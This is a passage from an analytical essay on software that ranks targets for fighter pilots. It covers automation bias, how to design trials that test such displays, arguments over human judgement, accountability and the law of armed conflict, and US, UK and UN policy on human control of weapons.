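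That trade-off is sensible for decoys, but in target selection it would remove the pilot's judgement just when the pilot was least able to use a veto, based on a computer's estimate of the pilot's mental state. An air force could prevent this by limiting automation of target selection to the "advisory" level, whatever the pilot's condition.

An RAF test pilot repeatedly flew the demonstration mission with success, though without the later additions for disorientation. Taylor and colleagues call the project a proof of concept and report no comparison with pilots who lacked the system. The project also dealt with defensive aids, new routes and disorientation, so it shows that letting pilots set the system's authority is feasible, but not that it improves the choice of targets.

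Saab has been working on a related idea, automation that explains itself to the pilot. Bergsten (2019) described the company's joint project with Linköping University as a way to help fighter pilots and controllers of unmanned aircraft understand automation, and to help novices become experts. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, contributed 8.06 million kronor to the work between 2017 and 2023, according to its *Self-Explanatory Automation for Fighter Aircraft*. Vinnova also reports that combat pilots took part in a shorter project, which ended in August 2024, and that Saab produced a description of a prototype and a plan for trials.

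Vinnova's *prototype and simulator study of pilot support for collaboration with unmanned aircraft* describes the next stage, a simulator study in which pilots direct unmanned aircraft by setting objectives and coordinating plans. These project descriptions give aims and completed plans but no figures on pilot performance. Until the simulator results appear, Saab's work cannot show whether explanations help a pilot catch a wrong suggestion.

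### How to test such a display

In a useful trial, researchers plant wrong suggestions, and the pilots do not know when to expect them. Most of these errors should conflict with something the pilot can see, since pilots could otherwise reject them only by luck. A few should be impossible to detect, to show how much pilots depend on the software when they cannot check it.

Deciding how often to plant mistakes is difficult. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time and makes 20 suggestions an hour, a pilot would spend an average of five hours in a simulator before seeing one mistake. Making the software fail more often saves time but teaches pilots to be more suspicious than they would be in service. Manzey and colleagues avoided this by giving students 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. But each person can meet a first failure only once, so this method needs many people. Suppose 40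 per cent of pilots follow a wrong suggestion with one display and 20 per cent with another. If each pilot sees one error, researchers need about 80 pilots for each display to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. None of the experiments with pilots described here had close to that many.

Trials should also leave some important contacts unmarked, as Yeh and Wickens did when they showed soldiers high-priority threats without a cue. The unmarked contact might be a dangerous aircraft in fifth place, or an airliner behind the marked target. In some cases the right answer should be to attack nothing. Without such cases, a display could score well because it makes pilots fast and accurate with the marked contact, even if it also makes them miss everything else.

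Even when experienced pilots disagree about which target should come first, researchers can measure how much a display influences the choice. They can put each of two near-equal contacts, such as B and C, at the top of the list for a random half of the pilots. If 70 per cent choose B when B is on top and 40 per cent choose B when C is on top, the order has shifted the choice by 30 percentage points. Repeating the test with a grouped list would show whether grouping removes this effect.

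Time limits in the tests have to match those in flight, which the Gripen pilots said range from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. Testers could run the same cases with limits of 5, 15 and 60 seconds while the pilot also flies the aircraft and answers the radio. A display that gives 90 per cent correct choices after 12 seconds is better than one that gives 80 per cent after 6 seconds, if the pilot has at least 12 seconds to choose. Testers should also retest pilots after several weeks of use, because a warning that works on the first day may have become routine by then.

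Wright and colleagues' convoy experiments are a good model for what to record. The researchers counted the wrong recommendations people accepted and the right ones they rejected, timed both kinds of decision, and measured workload and success at a separate target-spotting task. A cockpit trial needs the same measures, along with a group of pilots who see the contacts without any suggestion.

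## The case for human choice and the case against it

A trial can show which display leads pilots to better choices, but it can't settle whether pilots should make the choice. Even if software one day chose targets more accurately alone than with a pilot checking it, some people would object. They argue that a score omits facts that matter, that the law of armed conflict requires judgement, that someone has to answer for a death, and that a person who defers to a machine fails in a duty to judge. Each argument faces a serious objection, and some support a weaker conclusion than their defenders hope.

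### Facts missing from the score

The argument from missing facts has three premises: the right choice sometimes depends on facts that the software doesn't have, the pilot knows some of those facts, and the pilot uses them well enough to make up for the pilot's own mistakes.

The first premise is the easiest to defend, because even a lawful attack can be a mistake. An essay in War on the Rocks explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. In the essay's example, intelligence staff have found an enemy commander in a crowded district. A strike would be legal, but the building is close to a site of great cultural importance, and the commander is talking to a faction quietly exploring a ceasefire. Striking would almost certainly end the talks, but he is about to leave for an unknown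 destination, so the force might lose him if it waits.

The essay's author believes that no algorithm can resolve such a case, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that engineers can't add an input for a consideration nobody has thought of yet. They could add ceasefire talks to the inputs, and the author would like software to flag similar problems, such as the sensitivities of coalition partners.

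The second premise is weaker in a cockpit than at a headquarters. A pilot knows the flight plan and has heard the radio, but will rarely know about secret talks and may not know that a town lies beneath a contact 40 km away. The headquarters staff may know these things, but can pass them on only as orders or limits. Only experiments with fighter pilots can settle the third premise.

A defender of the ranking can reply that a fixed rule is at least consistent, because the same measurements give the same order however tired the pilot is. In November, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, made a similar point about AI in general in The Telegraph. He wrote that AI never tires, doesn't pass out under high acceleration and isn't mentally exhausted after a ten-hour mission, according to Vesti.bg's *Следващият изтребител на Великобритания може да е последният пилотиран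 самолет на ВВС* (2026). Human experts also disagree, as the 38 who ranked targets for Taşdemir and Atan did, so without a rule the choice may depend on who is flying. Lawyers can examine a written rule beforehand, and engineers can correct it on every aircraft at once.

But when a consistent rule is wrong, every pilot who follows it makes the same mistake. Suppose ten aircraft each meet the same unusual kind of contact. If each pilot independently has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging it, there will be two mistakes on average, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten follow a rule that has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about that kind of contact, the average is still two, but there is a one in five chance that all ten are wrong.

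The software may also be less consistent than it seems. In the three-contact example, a change of two percentage points in one probability put a different aircraft first, and engineers can retrain a learned model between flights. Consistency is a good reason to let software apply tests that people can state in advance, such as whether a missile can reach the target, but a poor reason to let it settle unusual cases.

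### Distinction and proportionality

The most relevant rules of the law of armed conflict here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected.

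The legal argument for human choice starts from the wording of these rules. The rules set no number for "excessive", and the expected advantage depends on the plan at that moment. Applying them therefore takes judgement in context, which software can't supply, so a person must choose the target.

Distinction requires less human judgement than it seems to, because whether a contact is a military aircraft is mostly a question of fact, which good sensors may answer better than a pilot can. When the evidence is mixed, however, someone has to judge how much certainty is enough. Proportionality is harder to automate, although militaries already use numbers for part of it. In the ceasefire example, the estimated civilian harm falls within a threshold, but the people who chose that threshold could not have known about this commander.

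The law governs whether a pilot may attack a particular contact, while a ranking is a suggested order of attack. If A, B and C are all enemy fighters over open sea, the law largely leaves the order to the attacker, and a pilot who accepts the software's order breaks no rule. If B is an airliner, the pilot may not attack it, wherever it ranks. The legal argument therefore supports having a person who checks what each target is and can refuse to attack it, but gives much less support to requiring a person to draw up the order.

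The order in which a pilot deals with targets sometimes affects which attacks are lawful. Suppose an enemy radar in a village matters only because it guides one hostile aircraft. Once the pilot has dealt with that aircraft, destroying the radar brings little military advantage, and the same expected harm to the villagers may now be excessive.

The strongest objection to human choice is that people misidentify targets too. The crew of USS Vincennes did so in 1988 despite having accurate data. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, blame cognitive biases for most errors in human judgement, and single out the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. Experience may not protect pilots who work with automation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission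 than inexperienced ones. If software identifies aircraft more accurately than people do, a rule that kept it out of the cockpit would lead to the deaths of civilians the law exists to protect.

This objection shows that pilots should have help identifying targets. It doesn't show that software should also choose among them, because an air force can install an identification aid without a ranking. Software can also check people's work. Targeting experts told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that an automated comparison with public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have caught the outdated database entry for the school in Minab.

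### Someone to answer for the choice

In its simplest form, the argument from accountability runs as follows:

1. When an attack kills the wrong people, someone must be able to explain it and, if it was a crime, face punishment.
2. Software can do neither.
3. So a person must choose the target.

The third line doesn't follow from the other two, because a state could hold the commander who authorised the software responsible even though no person picked the target. American targeting doctrine already makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tool they use. The argument also needs the premise that blaming a person is fair only if that person knew enough, and had enough freedom, to decide otherwise. Under that premise, a person's name on an approval form is not enough to make blaming them fair.

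Critics argue that a pilot who only approves the system's suggestions adds delay and takes the blame for its errors. An enemy aircraft closing at 400 metres a second covers 1.2 km during a three-second approval. If the pilot has no evidence to check in that time, the delay has no benefit. After a wrong attack, investigators will find the record of the pilot's button press more easily than the engineer's choice of weights or the outdated intelligence behind the target's label.

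Fear of blame can also push people towards the software. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict how defendants would behave but still preferred to use it, because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who prescribe outside the recommendations of a system called NarxCare risk being seen as "overprescribers" and even losing their licence. The researchers don't count this behaviour as automation bias, because these people don't overrate the software. A pilot could be in the same position, since overruling the box means having to defend a personal decision that he could otherwise have attributed to the software. A better display won't change that, but it might help if commanders treated mistakes made by following the box the same as mistakes made by overruling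 it.

Defenders of human choice can agree that approval without real judgment is worthless. Their best reply is to divide responsibility according to what each person could control. Engineers would answer for the ranking rule, intelligence staff for the data, commanders for the time limits and the level of automation, and pilots for the evidence in the cockpit. Investigators could assign responsibility this way only with good records. War on the Rocks cites a 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. For a ranked list, the aircraft would have to record the order on the screen, the readings behind it, the software version, and how long the pilot had before pressing the button.

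### The duty to judge

The fourth argument would apply even if the software were accurate and its records perfect. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement, and that they can fail in it in two ways. In weak automation bias, which the paper regards as a form of negligence, a person follows the machine's advice without looking at available evidence against it. In strong automation bias, which it calls deference, a person looks at the contrary evidence but follows the advice anyway, treating the machine's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

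People sometimes act against their own assessment. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, players of a trust game studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, while 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from AI encouraged it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. A trust game is very different from air combat, but the result is evidence that some people defer to AI in this way.

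A sceptic can answer that deferring is reasonable for someone who is unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, but with little confidence. The software rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data include too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but defers because the software is usually right. A pilot would be in the same position if targeting software marked a rare type of aircraft as hostile and the pilot knew that its training data contained few examples of that type.

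The example is persuasive because the officer knows of a specific weakness that is relevant to this case. Without such knowledge, the charge of bias is harder to support. Jovchevski and colleagues judge whether trust was excessive partly by whether the decision turned out wrong, but even advice that deserves trust will sometimes be wrong, so one bad outcome doesn't prove that following the advice was unreasonable.

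Insisting on the pilot's own judgement can also lead to more mistakes. In the earlier example, the software made 5 mistakes in 100 cases and the pilot alone made 20, so relying on the pilot would mean 15 more. The people who die in those cases gain nothing from the pilot's having thought hard. Jovchevski and colleagues partly accept this objection. They allow that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people can't verify in a reasonable time, if at all.

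The duty is therefore best understood as forbidding blind acceptance. A pilot who knows how the software has performed in similar conditions, looks for contrary evidence and finds none still exercises judgement when following its advice. Jovchevski and colleagues also worry that people who constantly defer may stop seeing themselves as legitimate decision-makers. These people may also lose the skill to judge, and would then be of little use when the software failed.

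### Choosing a target and stopping a missile

Pilots need time to fulfil a duty to judge, and a pilot under attack may have none. How much this matters depends on what the software does. The table compares three actions it might take.

| Action | What has to be true | Likely harm if the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release decoy flares | Something may be heading for the aircraft | Wasted flares, and perhaps too few for a later missile |
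| Shoot down an incoming missile | The object is a missile | The death of a crew, if it was a friendly aircraft |
| Attack another aircraft | It is a lawful target, and attacking it serves the mission | The death of civilians or allies, or a wider war |

Automatic flares are easy to justify, because a false alarm does little harm. Firing automatically at missiles is harder to justify, as the Patriot crews found in 2003, because it depends on how well the software can tell a missile from an aircraft. War on the Rocks describes automated air defences as working within narrow limits that people set in advance, so a person has already made a judgement about the type of threat, though not about the particular object.

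Cowen and Williams make a similar distinction. They prefer "management by consent", in which the machine waits for approval, to "management by exception", in which the machine acts unless a person stops it, except when there is almost no time to react. Their essay is about command systems facing very fast missiles and reports no experiment, so their preference is a design principle that still needs testing.

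A pilot usually has longer to choose a target than to react to a missile. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 20 km in 20 seconds, while contact B in the three-contact example is 100 seconds from arrival. The difficult case is an enemy aircraft that may fire within five seconds, when shooting first could be the pilot's best defence. Often the pilot can turn away while software handles the jamming and flares, and use the time gained to find out more about the aircraft. When that won't work and there is no way to check the software's mark, it is unfair to accuse a pilot who follows it of failing to judge. The commanders and engineers who accepted that software for that mission made the more important decisions.

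A lack of time does not always justify automating the choice of targets. Time is sometimes short because a planner demanded a faster pace or because the display hides evidence that pilots need too long to call up. A military can change both before the next flight.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want international law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person understands a use of force and can really decide whether it happens. In a hypothetical example, two pilots each see a box labelling an aircraft "hostile". The first has 40 seconds and a display showing that the label depends on a single doubtful radar signal, so the pilot waits for a second signal before attacking. The other has four seconds and no access to the evidence, and attacks. Both pilots choose to attack, but only the first has meaningful control. A rule that requires a human decision does little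 for the people being attacked unless it also requires enough time and access to the evidence.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Reviewers must check that a weapon system's design lets commanders and operators exercise that judgement. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorise or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

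The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it applies to some decision-support software but probably not all. It defines a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software helps to identify or prioritise them. A ranking built into a fighter's weapon system seems to fit this definition. Separate planning software such as Maven fits less clearly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive contains no specific testing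 protocols for AI.

The directive is of limited help for the two pilots. It calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand, which favours the first pilot's display. But it sets no minimum time and doesn't list the evidence an operator must see, so a reviewer could call the second pilot's four seconds "appropriate".

The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell in early September, but RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian report based on a Washington Post investigation, notes that no new version had appeared by the end of that month, which left the 2023 text as the latest known. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary about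 the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over force.

Software outside the directive has weaker protection. In 2021, the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four of the projects said their requirements didn't align with the principles, and officials from three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken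 at least first steps to follow the memo, and some projects were at an early stage. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, so it can't establish how common these gaps are, but it shows that projects can go ahead despite them.

### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. It hasn't released the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg journalists have reviewed it. According to their report, carried by NDTV, humans currently initiate actions, but a new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

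On the ten-level scale, that would mean moving from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to level 6 or above. Whether the monitor could still prevent a wrong attack would depend on how long they had to veto it, which none of the published extracts specifies.

The doctrine also warns the military against over-relying on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though Bloomberg found that it doesn't provide them. An appendix on earlier attempts at automation adds that automation doesn't replace human thinking.

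A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The reply doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official described present practice and the new chapter describes a possible future. But "in the loop" also covers the second pilot, who has a box and four seconds to decide. The reply also leaves open which decisions are "critical", and whether choosing the order of targets is one of them.

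### The Political Declaration and the UN talks

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is the international text that deals most directly with decision support, but it isn't legally binding. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision G, which urges states to train people who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand what a system can and can't do, so that they can make judgements that suit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. That wording covers a pilot with a ranked list as well as the operator of an autonomous weapon. But the provision relies on training and sets no standard for the display or for the time to decide.

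The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties, which make decisions by consensus. Under a provisional text from May 2025, states should take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

A later draft came closer to addressing priority suggestions, because it required a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike. According to RTVI, three people familiar with the closed talks told The Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats had that requirement removed at the end of a session that closed on 4 September 2026. The diplomats also had language on predictable and reliable operation and on ethical considerations removed. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN didn't answer the newspaper's questions, so the account depends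 on anonymous sources and documents.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

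Even a binding treaty might not cover a fighter whose pilot follows a ranked list but still fires the weapon, because the treaty talks are about systems that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest. These demands concern weapons, but the organisation has also held since 2019 that AI used for decision support should assist human decision-makers and not replace them. It also argues that people must keep control over decisions to use force, which would cover a choice that a pilot makes with software's help. This principle supports the first of the two pilots but doesn't specify how much time and evidence a person needs.

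### Britain's plans

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate" in the American directive, the phrase lets whoever judges the context decide how much involvement is required. The government also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

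Ministers and officials have since discussed loosening the requirement. In May 2026, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries won't accept the same limits. The Greek-language report *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (in.gr, 2026) adds that he saw no conflict between this and official policy. His position is compatible with the policy if "context-appropriate" involvement can mean no involvement during an attack, but then the policy guarantees very little.

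His argument about adversaries is also incomplete. A faster enemy is a reason to speed up the slow steps, and choosing the target may not be one of them. War on the Rocks accepts that matching rivals is a minimum, but warns that democracies that give up oversight to do so also weaken their alliances.

Decision support is a large part of the British programme. In January, the Ministry of Defence gave 26 companies four-year contracts under Asgard, a project to help land forces find and strike targets faster. The contracts cover the "Decide" stage, between sensing a target and attacking it, which is when a system would suggest priorities. Since becoming prime minister in the summer, Andy Burnham has agreed AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), the country's defence plan allocates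 more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticised the plans over human control and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody could tell whether faster decisions were killing more civilians.

Smyth expects the RAF's next fighter, which Britain is building with Italy and Japan, to be its last with a pilot on board. He wrote that AI should strengthen human judgement and would not replace human responsibility for military decisions. Anyone choosing a target for the uncrewed aircraft that follow would have to do so over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In Ukraine, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct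 human control.
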